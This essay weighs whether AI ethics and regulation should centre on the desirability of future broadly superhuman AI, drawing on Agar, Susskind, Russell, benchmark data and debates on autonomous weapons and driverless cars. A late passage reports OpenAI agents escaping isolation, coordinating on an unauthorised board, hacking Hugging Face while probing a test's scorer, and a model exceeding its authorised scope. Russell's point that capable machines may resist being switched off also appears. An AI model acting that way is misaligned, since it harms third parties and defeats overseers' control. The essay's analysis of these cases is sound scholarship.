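# Whether AI Ethics and Regulation Should Be Guided by Today's Systems or by Future AI That Outperforms Humans

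## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Much of the debate on the ethics and regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) concerns systems already in use, such as software that ranks job applicants, chatbots that confidently state falsehoods, and models trained on other people's personal data. Other writing concerns systems that nobody has built yet, which would do most of what people do and do it better. The long-run claim is that today's debates on AI ethics and regulation should be guided by the question of whether future AI that outperforms humans in most activities is desirable for society.

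No standard text appears to set out the claim. Its parts come from writers who disagree on much else, and some of them would reject the claim as a whole. The most similar argument is in Klotz's *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026). Most writing on the ethics of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks) deals with alignment, the problem of getting such a system to pursue goals consistent with human values. Klotz objects that this work assumes a yes to the "logically prior question" of whether to build AGI at all. OpenAI's statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* illustrates his point. It lists how to govern these systems, how to distribute their benefits fairly and how to share access fairly as questions for a global conversation, but not whether to build them.

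Klotz targets the literature on AGI, though. The long-run claim also covers the debates on hiring software and chatbots, and that wider scope needs an argument.

### The argument in five steps

1. Companies will probably build broadly superhuman AI (AI that outperforms humans in most activities) unless society chooses otherwise.
2. Its effects on society would far exceed those of current systems.
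3. The defects of current systems reveal little about whether it is desirable.
4. Choices that people make now affect whether companies build it, and how.
5. So its desirability should govern current debates on AI ethics and regulation.

Part of the evidence for step 1 comes from developers' own announcements. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes human-level AGI as a "concrete next-decade target" for many of the largest AI organisations. This is a goal rather than a forecast, and the report also says that progress under current methods may reach its limits by the end of this decade.

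The word "unless" in step 1 matters because it means the claim does not treat such AI as inevitable. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) describes the view that AGI or superintelligence is inevitable as technological determinism, the belief that technology advances by its own logic whatever people decide. Supporters of the long-run claim ought to welcome this criticism, because if such AI were inevitable, asking whether society wants it might affect how people prepare but not whether it arrives.

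Step 2 is open to dispute. Genewein and colleagues think that AGI could radically change the economy, education, science, politics and culture. They also mention Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's rival view that AI may turn out to be a "normal technology", with effects that are no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone and that arrive slowly enough for societies to adapt. If that view is right, the word "far" has to be dropped from step 2, and the conclusion is somewhat less urgent.

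Step 3 has well-known defenders, including the philosopher Nicholas Agar, the law and technology writer Richard Susskind and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It is a fairly modest point. If a chatbot misreads an X-ray, the hospital learns something about that chatbot but very little about whether society should want a machine that reads every X-ray better than any radiologist.

In *What do we want from AI?*, Fisher doubts half of step 4. He thinks too many factors are at work for anyone to slow deployment much or for long, so he sets aside the calls for a pause and offers 18 principles or goals for the AI that people do want. This doesn't undermine the other half of the step, because principles would be pointless unless choices still affected how developers build AI.

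Even if all four premises are true, step 5 does not follow from them alone, because the premises describe the world and the conclusion is about what people should do. The argument also needs a principle, something like "public debate should attend to large effects that present choices can still alter". Few people would object to that principle, but "attend to" is much weaker than the conclusion's "govern", and this difference causes a good part of the argument's trouble.

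### Three strengths of "govern"

The desirability of broadly superhuman AI could be the only question that debates on AI ethics and regulation should address. It could be the question to settle first, or to favour when time and money are short. Or it could be one of several questions, important in its own right and still in need of attention however much work is done on current defects.

The five steps show that the question of broadly superhuman AI is large and still open, and that nobody can answer it by listing what is wrong with current products. That is good support for giving the question a weight of its own. Its position is roughly that of a bypass that a town is deciding whether to build. Potholes in the high street are no argument for or against the bypass, and a councillor who talks only about potholes is avoiding the larger decision. The council still has to fill them, but it can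 do so before, during or after the vote.

It is hardly any support for making it the only question. An applicant whom biased software turned away has a complaint that stands whatever society later decides about superhuman machines. A defender of "only" would have to add that complaints like hers carry no weight, or that they depend on the answer to the larger question, and nothing in steps 1 to 4 comes near to either. (The bypass comparison does fail in one respect. Filling a pothole has no effect on the bypass, whereas a liability rule that a parliament writes for hiring software may later bind the makers of something far more capable. Work on present systems and work on future ones overlap more than roads do.)

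"First" is harder to judge because it can mean first in logic or first in importance. Klotz has a case about logic, since alignment research is preparation for building AGI and so assumes that building it is worthwhile. But someone who thinks that nobody should build AGI still has good reason to fund alignment research if they expect a rival to build it anyway. The argument also does not apply to hiring software, because regulating it requires no assumptions about AGI. A claim about importance would require estimates of how likely AGI is, how much a year of debate now would change the outcome, and how much the same year of effort would help people harmed by current systems, none of which the premises provide.

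Other researchers distrust any single organising question of this kind. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that focusing on the highly contested notion of AGI undermines the research community's ability to choose good goals. It names six traps, including an "Illusion of Consensus" and "Presuming Value-Neutrality", and calls for goals that are specific and for pursuing several at once. The paper objects to AGI as a goal, and someone who doubts that superhuman AI is desirable may well agree. But the objection also bears on the long-run claim, because a public debate about whether people want "AGI" will not settle much if each participant means something different by the word.

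### What it means to outperform humans in most activities

Definitions of AGI differ. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, cites a 1997 definition from the context of international security, which describes systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and can be used in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Genewein and colleagues set a lower bar, requiring only the performance of the median human on most cognitive tasks, although they expect the first such system to be superhuman on many of them already.

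Superintelligence, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard definition, is an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. Genewein and colleagues use a stricter definition, a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any person, meets neither definition because it excels only at Go.

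Broadly superhuman AI, the subject of the long-run claim, falls between AGI and superintelligence. It must outperform people, while AGI may only equal them. Superintelligence must surpass the best human in nearly all activities, but broadly superhuman AI only has to do better than people in most activities and need not surpass the best human in each. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in a similar way but counts only economically valuable work. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI once also required a system to generate maximum returns of around $100 billion or more for early investors before it counted as AGI.

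The philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to the restriction in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, arguing that OpenAI's wording removes everything without a market price from the definition of intelligence. She also criticises the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio for defining superhuman AI as a system that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks", and questions whether everything a human being does is a task. Playing with one's child is intelligent behaviour, she writes, but anyone who treats it as a search for the most efficient solution is doing it wrong. She objects to the word "superhuman" as well. People use it for something like a human but more so, as with Superman, and they do not call aeroplanes superhuman, although aeroplanes are faster than any runner. She thinks that applying the word to a machine that feels nothing devalues what it is to be human.

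The long-run claim can drop the word without losing much, because Steps 1 to 5 depend on what the systems do and would not change if the systems had no inner life. The objection about price is more damaging. If "most activities" meant most paid activities, a society could have broadly superhuman AI while people still raised children, kept up friendships and cared for the old better than any machine. It would be odd to judge whether that society was better off by looking only at paid activities.

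So the definition should count unpaid activities as well as paid ones. An AI system outperforms humans at an activity if it does the activity better than the people who ordinarily do it, by the standards of the people it serves. The system is broadly superhuman if this holds for most activities that have such standards. The comparison has to be with people as they are now. As Genewein and colleagues point out, better tools make people more capable too, and a threshold that rises with the tools might never be crossed. The count excludes activities that matter because a particular person does them, such as visiting a friend in hospital, since there is no performance to compare. If these activities make up a large share of what people care about, "most activities" covers less of human life than it seems to.

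Vallor wants AI to handle environmental clean-up, infrastructure maintenance and tax forms, but not to replace people in media, design and the arts. She is already answering the question of whether AI is desirable, and her answer depends on the task.

### Desirable, useful, safe and permissible

The phrase "societal desirability" comes from research policy. In *A vision of Responsible Research and Innovation*, von Schomberg (2013) observes that states require a company to show that its product is effective, safe and of adequate quality before selling it. They have no formal procedure for weighing the good the product does, so market success has to serve as proof. He therefore includes societal desirability in his definition of responsible innovation, alongside ethical acceptability and sustainability. Von Schomberg and Hankins, in *International handbook on responsible innovation*, take this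 definition to capture what the field has in common. For the long-run claim, a technology is desirable if society would be better with it than without it, counting the total benefit and also who benefits, who holds control and who consented.

A system is useful if it serves the purposes of whoever runs it, and those purposes may be bad. *The real AI nightmare* (2024), an opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, uses factory farming as an example. Tyson Foods and other large producers have begun to experiment with AI that feeds animals and monitors their growth. Software that did exactly what these owners wanted would probably increase the scale of the cruelty and leave fewer sympathetic people there to object. People who think factory farming is wrong therefore have more reason to oppose the software the better it works.

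Safety is only part of what makes an AI system desirable. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that AGI would do no harm if nobody built it, but rejects that option because it would also mean giving up the benefits. Price and Vold, in *Living with artificial intelligence*, ask whether a powerful AI that reliably keeps to human values would end up having to police those values, in which case people would give up some autonomy in exchange for safety. Conversely, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It*, under *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, predict that superintelligence will very probably kill everyone if developers continue on the current path, but still think humanity should build it someday.

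An act is permissible if no law or moral rule forbids it. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats permissibility as the properly ethical part of many AI controversies. On this view, job loss is not in itself an ethical problem, but whether it is permissible in given circumstances is an ethical question. A company that replaces its translators with software after fair notice and generous severance pay may be acting entirely permissibly, and so may every other company that does the same. Even if they all are, whether a society that has stopped employing translators is better than one that kept them is a separate question about desirability.

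### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

People often describe the dispute over the long-run claim as one between near-term and long-term issues. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) found that writers use these terms for four different things. "Capabilities" refers to whether the issue involves current AI or much more advanced AI, and "impacts" to when the issue affects society. "Certainty" refers to how well anyone understands the issue, and "extremity" to how large its effects might be. Each of the four is a spectrum, and biased hiring software is far from the loss of human control over AI on most of them, though not all.

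| Dimension | Biased hiring software | Loss of human control |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Current systems | Much more advanced systems |
| Impacts | Immediate for the applicant, possibly decades for inequality | Begin when such systems arrive; perhaps permanent |
| Certainty | Fairly well understood | Speculative |
| Extremity | Limited in each case, large in total if many employers use the software | Up to the whole of humanity |

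The usual labels are most misleading in the row for impacts. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask how injustices that current algorithms perpetuate might have lasting, even irreversible, consequences for inequality, a question that falls between the two camps and that both have tended to neglect. Loss of control is a distant concern only if the systems that could cause it are far off, and Genewein and colleagues think AGI may come within reach in a decade or less.

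Confusing the dimensions has led people to argue about the wrong question. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with survey data suggesting that experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not assume it was imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone argue that Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and tractable it was to work on the problem at the time.

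Despite its name, the long-run claim is mainly about a system's capabilities. If companies built a system with those capabilities in 2030, the claim would concern the very near future. The claim also does not depend on longtermism, which AlgorithmWatch defines as the idea that the far-future effects of our actions should dominate decisions relative to present concerns. Someone who cares only about people now alive could accept all five steps if they expected such systems within those people's lifetimes.

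## Why today's defects may be a poor guide to AI policy

Agar, Susskind and Russell all defend step 3 of the argument, the premise that the defects of current systems reveal little about whether broadly superhuman AI is desirable. Agar's defense concerns how people forecast, Susskind's concerns what they look at when they judge a machine, and Russell's concerns what happens if research succeeds. Whether the defects actually go away is a separate empirical question, and the record since 2023 is mixed.

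### Present bias and its opposite

In *How to Be Human in the Digital Economy* (2019), Agar warns against a "present bias" about computers, the habit of judging what AI will mean for society by what current machines can do. Suppose a government decided in 2019 that it needed no policy on automated surgery because no machine could do a surgeon's job. The government would be right about the machines of 2019, but it would be using them to predict the whole career of a surgeon who started training that year and may still be working in 2060.

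Agar expects machines to improve. According to Penguin Random House's summary of *How to Be Human in the Digital Economy*, automation could put surgeons, airline pilots and cab drivers out of work, along with accountants, baristas and cashiers, because machines will do these jobs more accurately and at lower cost. He worries that people will lose agency to machines that work well.

Five years later, Agar and Whatley described the opposite mistake in *The blind spot that Silicon Valley hype-artists love to exploit* (2024). They define "horizon bias" as the tendency to believe that whatever experts can envisage doing with technology is close at hand. They trace it partly to memory, because people remember the end of smallpox and the moon landing but forget the many promises that came to nothing. Ignorance adds to it, because the less someone knows about biology, the more seems possible there.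 The bias can create a moral hazard, in which people stop worrying about carbon emissions because they expect some future machine to remove the carbon.

AI regulation carries a similar hazard, because a regulator who expects the next model to be fair has an excuse for leaving applicants rejected by the current model without a remedy.

Policymakers can heed both warnings, because present bias is mostly a mistake about what machines will eventually do and horizon bias is a mistake about when they will do it. Susskind takes roughly this position. At a legal policy conference reported in Legal Futures' *Susskind*, he called short-term claims about AI in law "hugely exaggerated" and the long-term impact "grossly understated".

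However, "bias" is not always the right word for expecting a limitation to last, because some limitations do last.

### Process-thinkers and outcome-thinkers

Susskind's *How to Think About AI* (2025) tries to explain why clever people disagree so completely about the same machine. The book distinguishes process-thinkers, who want to know how a system works, from outcome-thinkers, who want to know what results it brings. Publishers Weekly's review of the book gives his two examples, the linguist Noam Chomsky for process and the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger for outcomes. Open Legal Blog Archive's *Why Some People Get AI Wrong* (2025) puts the contrast bluntly, saying that Chomsky thinks AI is more or less worthless while Kissinger is full of praise for it.

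Behind the distinction is an error that Susskind calls the "AI fallacy", the assumption that computers can do clever things only by copying the way people do them. In Legal Futures, he gives the lawyer's version, which is that legal work requires thought, machines cannot think, and lawyers' jobs are therefore safe. The inference fails because clients pay for a result, and a machine may reach it by other means. In *AI Could Reshape Humanity And We Have No Plan For It* (Marr, 2025), Susskind recalls making the same point to 2,000 neurosurgeons, telling them that patients want health, not neurosurgeons. A system that warned of a disease early enough would make surgery unnecessary, even if it could not operate on anyone.

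People apply the fallacy mainly to themselves. Susskind calls this "not-us thinking", and according to the ABA Journal, he finds that most people can see the promise of AI in every profession but their own.

Michael Cross, who reviewed the book for the Law Gazette, writes that process-thinking risks regulating today's technology instead of what is about to arrive. Gibb (2025), in *Controlling AI is the great challenge of our age*, finds a similar message in the book, that governments should prepare for future machines that match or exceed human performance as well as manage the generative AI that exists now. For example, an official might learn that a chatbot works by predicting the next word, conclude that it will only ever produce text, and draft rules about text, such as labels for machine-written articles and penalties for false statements. If developers then connect the same kind of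 model to tools and let it work alone for hours, those rules may be sensible but cover very little of what it does.

The distinction between process and outcome classifies people better than it classifies arguments, because people on both sides use how a system works to predict what it will do. That is often the best evidence available. Susskind himself told Marr that the computing power available to train AI doubles every six months, which means 20 doublings in a decade and "a 1-billion-fold increase". (Twenty doublings are about a million-fold increase, which is still enormous, so the figure is about a thousand times too high.) Predicting the abilities of future machines from the supply of chips is reasoning from process to outcome. A critic of AI who predicts a lasting weakness from the training method reasons the same way but reaches a different conclusion.

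People also value some activities for the process itself. *What Will Remain for People to Do*, by the economist Daniel Susskind, Richard's son, gives the example of chess, which is more popular than ever although no human can beat the best programs. Daniel Susskind does not attribute this to a defect in the programs, and objections to automation based on the value of the process would remain however much the machines improved.

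### Russell's question

Russell (2022) begins *If We Succeed* by listing present harms: cybercrime, surveillance, disinformation, bias, autonomous weapons and the loss of human roles in work and relationships. He says that other essays in the same volume deal with these admirably, and turns to general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can quickly learn to perform at a high level wherever humans can. He says the question "What if we succeed?" is seldom considered in the AI literature. Alan Turing considered it in 1951 and expected machines to take control at some stage.

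This is a division of labour. Russell doesn't claim that bias matters less because superhuman AI would matter more.

In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, designers give a machine a fixed objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. But nobody can write down everything people care about. Leaving something out does little harm while the machine is weak, because it finds few surprising ways to reach the objective and someone can switch it off. A more capable machine will find more such ways, and it may act in advance to prevent anyone from interfering. Russell compares this to the genie who grants three wishes, where the third wish always undoes the first two.

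A system can be bad at its task or have the wrong task. Progress in AI removes the first problem but, if Russell is right, makes the second worse.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell disputes this. In a 2019 New York Times essay, she argued that general intelligence cannot exist without common sense and social judgment, so a machine that had it would use them to temper its actions. On her view, the problem of badly specified objectives is another result of machines' lack of intelligence and would fade as they became more intelligent. This disagreement is important for step 3, and recent events bear on it.

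Russell also explains why defects are unlikely to deter developers. He estimates that general-purpose AI could raise everyone on Earth to the living standard of the 88th percentile in the United States, which would increase world output from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the gain has a present value of $13.5 quadrillion if it arrives at once. Sums that large give companies ample reason to fix defects that stop their products from working, but much less reason to fix defects that harm people other than their customers.

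### Measured progress since 2023

Daniel Susskind argues that machines have often exceeded the limits economists set for them. He cites an influential 2003 paper that limited machines to "routine" tasks, and a later claim that they would struggle with any task that needed social intelligence. He prefers to assume "task encroachment", in which machines take over more tasks gradually and unpredictably, but without stopping.

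In his spring 2022 essay, Russell described the language understanding of existing systems as "brittle and often parrot-like". He thought it likely that within a decade the field would swing back from deep learning towards modular systems built on logic and probability, partly because deep learning performed poorly in important respects. That could still happen by 2032, but language understanding has quickly become less brittle, and the systems are still large neural networks.

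The table shows how quickly AI performance has changed on two measures. METR's time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, here 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. ARC-AGI-3 is the ARC Prize Foundation's set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that come without instructions, and humans can solve all of them. The first three horizons come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and the later two from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026). The puzzle scores come from the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

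| Measure | Date | System | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR 50% time horizon | March 2023 | GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes |
| | February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes |
| | August 2025 | GPT-5 | 214 minutes |
| | February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| | March 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
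| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

Both series are less reliable than they look. METR corrected its method in March 2026 and cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. The January figures do not reflect this correction, but it makes little difference to a rise of more than 270-fold. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with clear criteria for success, unlike much office work. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length, so the series has no reliable values after the spring of 2026.

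The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on the harness, the software that passes each screen to the model and manages what it remembers. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which the ARC Prize Foundation uses to compare different companies' systems. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context. The gap between these scores therefore reflects the change of harness rather than progress over time, but the rise from 0.50% in March is hard to explain without such progress.

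Factual errors have not declined as steadily. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) reports results on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. The older model, o1, gave false answers 16% of the time, while its more capable successor, o3, did so 33% of the time. o3 also gave more correct answers, 59% against 47%, and OpenAI attributed both increases to o3 making more claims.

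Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that testing is one cause of hallucination. Most tests give a model no credit for admitting that it doesn't know, so developers who train for high scores are training models to guess. A comparison that OpenAI published with the paper fits this explanation well. On a test of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and declined 52%. On this test at least, the newer model knew no more than the older one, and it made about a third as many errors because it declined to answer more often.

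These 2025 results do not measure the error rates of late-2026 models. But they show that a defect can get worse as capability rises and then shrink for a reason that has little to do with capability.

### Defects that shrink, persist or arrive later

Some defects come from a plain lack of ability. A model that loses track of a two-hour task, or fails at an unfamiliar puzzle, usually has a successor that does better. The chatbot that misreads an X-ray probably belongs here too. For defects like these, Agar's warning is sound, and a policy that relies on them will not last long. (Losing a defect does not guarantee that anyone will use the machine. Daniel Susskind mentions robots that fold laundry more productively than people do and that hardly anyone buys, because a human cleaner costs less.)

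Reliability is a more awkward case, because the length of task that models can do 80% of the time is growing fast but is still well short of the length they can do half the time. METR's first paper on time horizons, in March 2025, estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do tasks of about an hour 50% of the time (its 50% horizon), but tasks of only about 15 minutes 80% of the time (its 80% horizon). The paper found that both horizons had been doubling at nearly the same rate. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a more recent doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% horizon.

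The arithmetic explains why this matters. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the chance of success against the logarithm of task length. If the gap between the two horizons is exactly fourfold, the curve takes a simple form:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{H}{t}$$

where *p* is the chance of success, *H* the 50% horizon and *t* the length of the task. Take a system with a horizon of 16 hours. Its 80% horizon is 4 hours, its 95% horizon is about 50 minutes, and its 99% horizon is just under 10 minutes. This is an extrapolation, since the curve could become steeper in later models and there is little data near 99%. But it shows how a machine can be superhuman in speed and impressive in range while remaining a poor choice for any long job in which one failure in a hundred is too many.

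Reliability on a fixed task does improve. By the same formula, the chance of completing a one-hour task rises from 50% for a system with a one-hour horizon to 94% for one with a 16-hour horizon. But people hand over longer tasks as soon as a system seems ready for them, so the failure rate they encounter may stay much the same.

Bias that a system inherits from an institution persists for a different reason. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined software that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. The software predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the software rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised the Black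 share of patients who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The software predicted costs reasonably well, and a far better model with the same target would have reproduced the disparity, perhaps more faithfully. The target had to change, and a hospital could have changed it with the technology it already had. Market pressure is also weak here, since the customer was the hospital rather than the patients who missed out.

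Other harms grow as systems improve. Alex Beattie, in NZ Books' review of *How To Be Human In The Digital Economy*, complains that worry about distant automation blinds people to how Facebook and Google already affect their behaviour, and mentions how many people cannot put down their phones. A feed that keeps someone scrolling is working as designed, and a more capable system with the same objective would presumably do this better. This is a mild, everyday example of Russell's badly specified objective.

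In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own through software tools) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that some 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked.

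Nobody could have discovered this problem by listing the faults of GPT-4 in 2023. That model could manage only three or four minutes of skilled work, so it could not have sustained such an operation, whatever its objective. Mitchell might reply that agents with real common sense would have stopped. She may be right, but these agents could coordinate in the hundreds and still did not stop, which suggests that AI systems can become competent well before they develop the judgment she expects to come with competence.

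OpenAI's next decision supports the same conclusion. Reuters (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company dropped the October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This evidence is weaker than that for the Hugging Face attack, because it comes from a press report and gives no failure rate. Neither episode establishes that such behaviour must increase with every new model, and developers may learn to train it away, as they seem to have partly done with guessing. Still, only a fairly capable system can exceed its authority, and in this case greater capability had not fixed the problem.

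### How far the premise holds

Step 3 is too broad. A present defect is evidence about future systems when its cause is likely to persist, and the causes here differ widely. Some failures result from a lack of skill, which is disappearing quickly, so they are weak evidence about future systems. Others result from institutions' choices, such as using cost as a stand-in for sickness, and will last as long as institutions keep making those choices. A badly specified objective may do more damage in a more capable system than it does now.

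Susskind's advice is therefore only half right. Outcome-thinking keeps legislators from dismissing a technology because of how it works, but it doesn't help them tell the X-ray error from the hospital software, since both look like a machine giving wrong answers. To tell them apart, someone has to use process-thinking and ask why the answers are wrong.

People can also misjudge the cause of a defect. Russell attributed the weaknesses of AI systems in 2022 to deep learning itself, but many of them turned out to be specific to the deep learning of that time. It is just as easy to make the opposite error and assume that the next model will fix everything.

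How much weight to give present evidence depends partly on how gradually AI changes. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* holds that its framework is the right way to think about AI's effects unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. If change is gradual, regulators will see most new defects in mild forms first and can learn from them. A discontinuity would leave them with less relevant evidence, though defects that come from institutions would probably remain, because a sudden advance in AI does not by itself change what a hospital asks it to predict.

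Regulators can ask what would have to change for a defect to disappear. If a better model would be enough, as with garbled answers, a rule against the defect will soon be out of date. Hiring software that learns from a firm's past decisions needs a different kind of rule, one that makes the firm justify what the software is predicting. That rule would also apply to a system that outperformed every human recruiter.

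## Which objections would remain if the systems worked

Some people would object to a firm's hiring software even if it never misjudged an applicant. We can sort objections to an AI system by supposing that it performs its task perfectly and asking what is still wrong. The objections that still apply are defect-independent, and the rest are defect-dependent.

If a chatbot that keeps a lonely old woman company forgets what she told it yesterday, or gives her dangerous advice about her pills, the objection lapses when developers fix the fault. *The wrong question about AI*, a blog post, raises an objection that no software update would answer. It grants that chatbots can already produce empathic conversation, but argues that relationships between people should be far down the list of things to automate, and that society should invest in care workers and community programmes instead.

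He also admits that a chatbot might be better than nothing. This matters because the test involves imagining a perfect machine in an otherwise unchanged world. If nobody will pay for care workers, the woman may have no company without the chatbot. An objection that still applies to a perfect chatbot can therefore be outweighed by the harm of leaving her alone.

### Weapons that obey the laws of war

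Philosophers worked through much of this in the debate on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, argued that robots might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, did not expect them to be perfect. (The US Army Research Office helped to fund his research, as Arkin notes in a later essay.)

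A robot can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target, because it has no need to protect itself. It feels no fear or anger. People under stress tend to fit new information into a story they already believe. This tendency, called "scenario fulfillment", may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and a robot need not be prone to it. A robot could also combine information from more sources than a soldier can, and report crimes by the soldiers around it.

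Arkin takes his human baseline from a 2006 report by the US Army's Surgeon General on troops in Iraq. About 10% of soldiers and marines said they had mistreated civilians, by hitting them or needlessly damaging their property. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines thought that troops should treat civilians with dignity and respect, and 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent civilian. These figures come from survey answers and don't count crimes, and Arkin was comparing real soldiers with robots that nobody had built. He lists telling combatants from civilians among the "daunting problems" that remain.

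If he is right, though, the most common objection to such weapons, that they will kill the wrong people, eventually becomes an argument for them. Opponents who want a permanent ban need an objection that doesn't depend on the weapons making mistakes.

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow asked who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. The programmers could not have foreseen it, the commander did not choose the target, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is wrong, because a just war requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it.

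Much of this argument no longer applies if the systems work. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* points out that if robots never made mistakes, there would be no reason to worry about their mistakes. Similarly, if a weapon never committed a war crime, there would be no crime for which nobody could be held responsible. Sparrow's principle also covers lawful killing, so that part of the argument remains. But a commander who knows what a weapon will do can be held responsible for its lawful killings, just as he is for those of an artillery shell. In Sparrow's argument, the commander escapes blame because the machine is unpredictable, and a perfect machine would be predictable in the respects that matter here.

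Peter Asaro's objection would remain however few errors the weapons made. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), he argued that killing lawfully requires a person to consider whether to take the life in question, and that nobody may delegate this decision to a machine. But it is hard to say when the person must consider it. A commander who sends a robot to destroy the tanks in a valley has considered whether to kill their crews, though not each crew separately. A gunner who shells the same valley hasn't considered each crew separately either.

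In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) found many of the existing arguments insubstantial and offered two of their own. One is that no set of rules can capture moral judgment, so a machine that follows rules will make moral mistakes. This objection depends on the machine making mistakes, so it would not apply to one that worked. It has also lost some of its force since 2015, because developers now train systems on examples instead of writing out rules, though whether such systems exercise moral judgment is still an open question.

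Their other argument is that a machine cannot act for the right reasons. On this view, an autonomous weapon is like a soldier who kills only lawful targets but cannot grasp why it matters whom he kills. Most people would be uneasy about an army that recruited such soldiers as a matter of policy, even if their conduct was flawless.

This objection would remain in full if the systems worked, but it has an awkward implication. It applies to a landmine that can tell soldiers from children but not to an ordinary landmine, because only the first chooses whom to kill. Purves and colleagues accept this and reply that other reasons can outweigh their objection, as they would in the case of the mine. The same reply would count in favour of Arkin's robots if they spared large numbers of civilians.

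Soldiers' reluctance to fire may restrain war, and a perfectly obedient robot would not have it. Arkin does not raise this objection, but he reports evidence of the reluctance. Of 400 men the US Army interviewed in the Second World War, only 15% had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80% had had the opportunity. Arkin treats this reluctance as a sign of how hard it is to train people to fight. Historians have since disputed the figures.

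### Driverless cars and the case for human driving

Machines already outperform people at driving in some places, so the test takes less imagination for driving. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, compared with 3.77 for human drivers.

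The company calculated these figures itself, though from crash reports that federal regulators require. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made an independent comparison. Its researchers read the reports and kept only the crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a third comparison, which uses insurance claims.

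| Source | Driverless miles | Human comparison group | Result for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million | All passenger-vehicle drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways | 82% fewer injury crashes; 95% fewer with serious injury or death |
| IIHS | About 50 million | All drivers in the same places and years | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes |
| *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* | 25.3 million | Drivers of the newest cars, with modern driver assistance | 86% fewer property-damage claims; 90% fewer injury claims |

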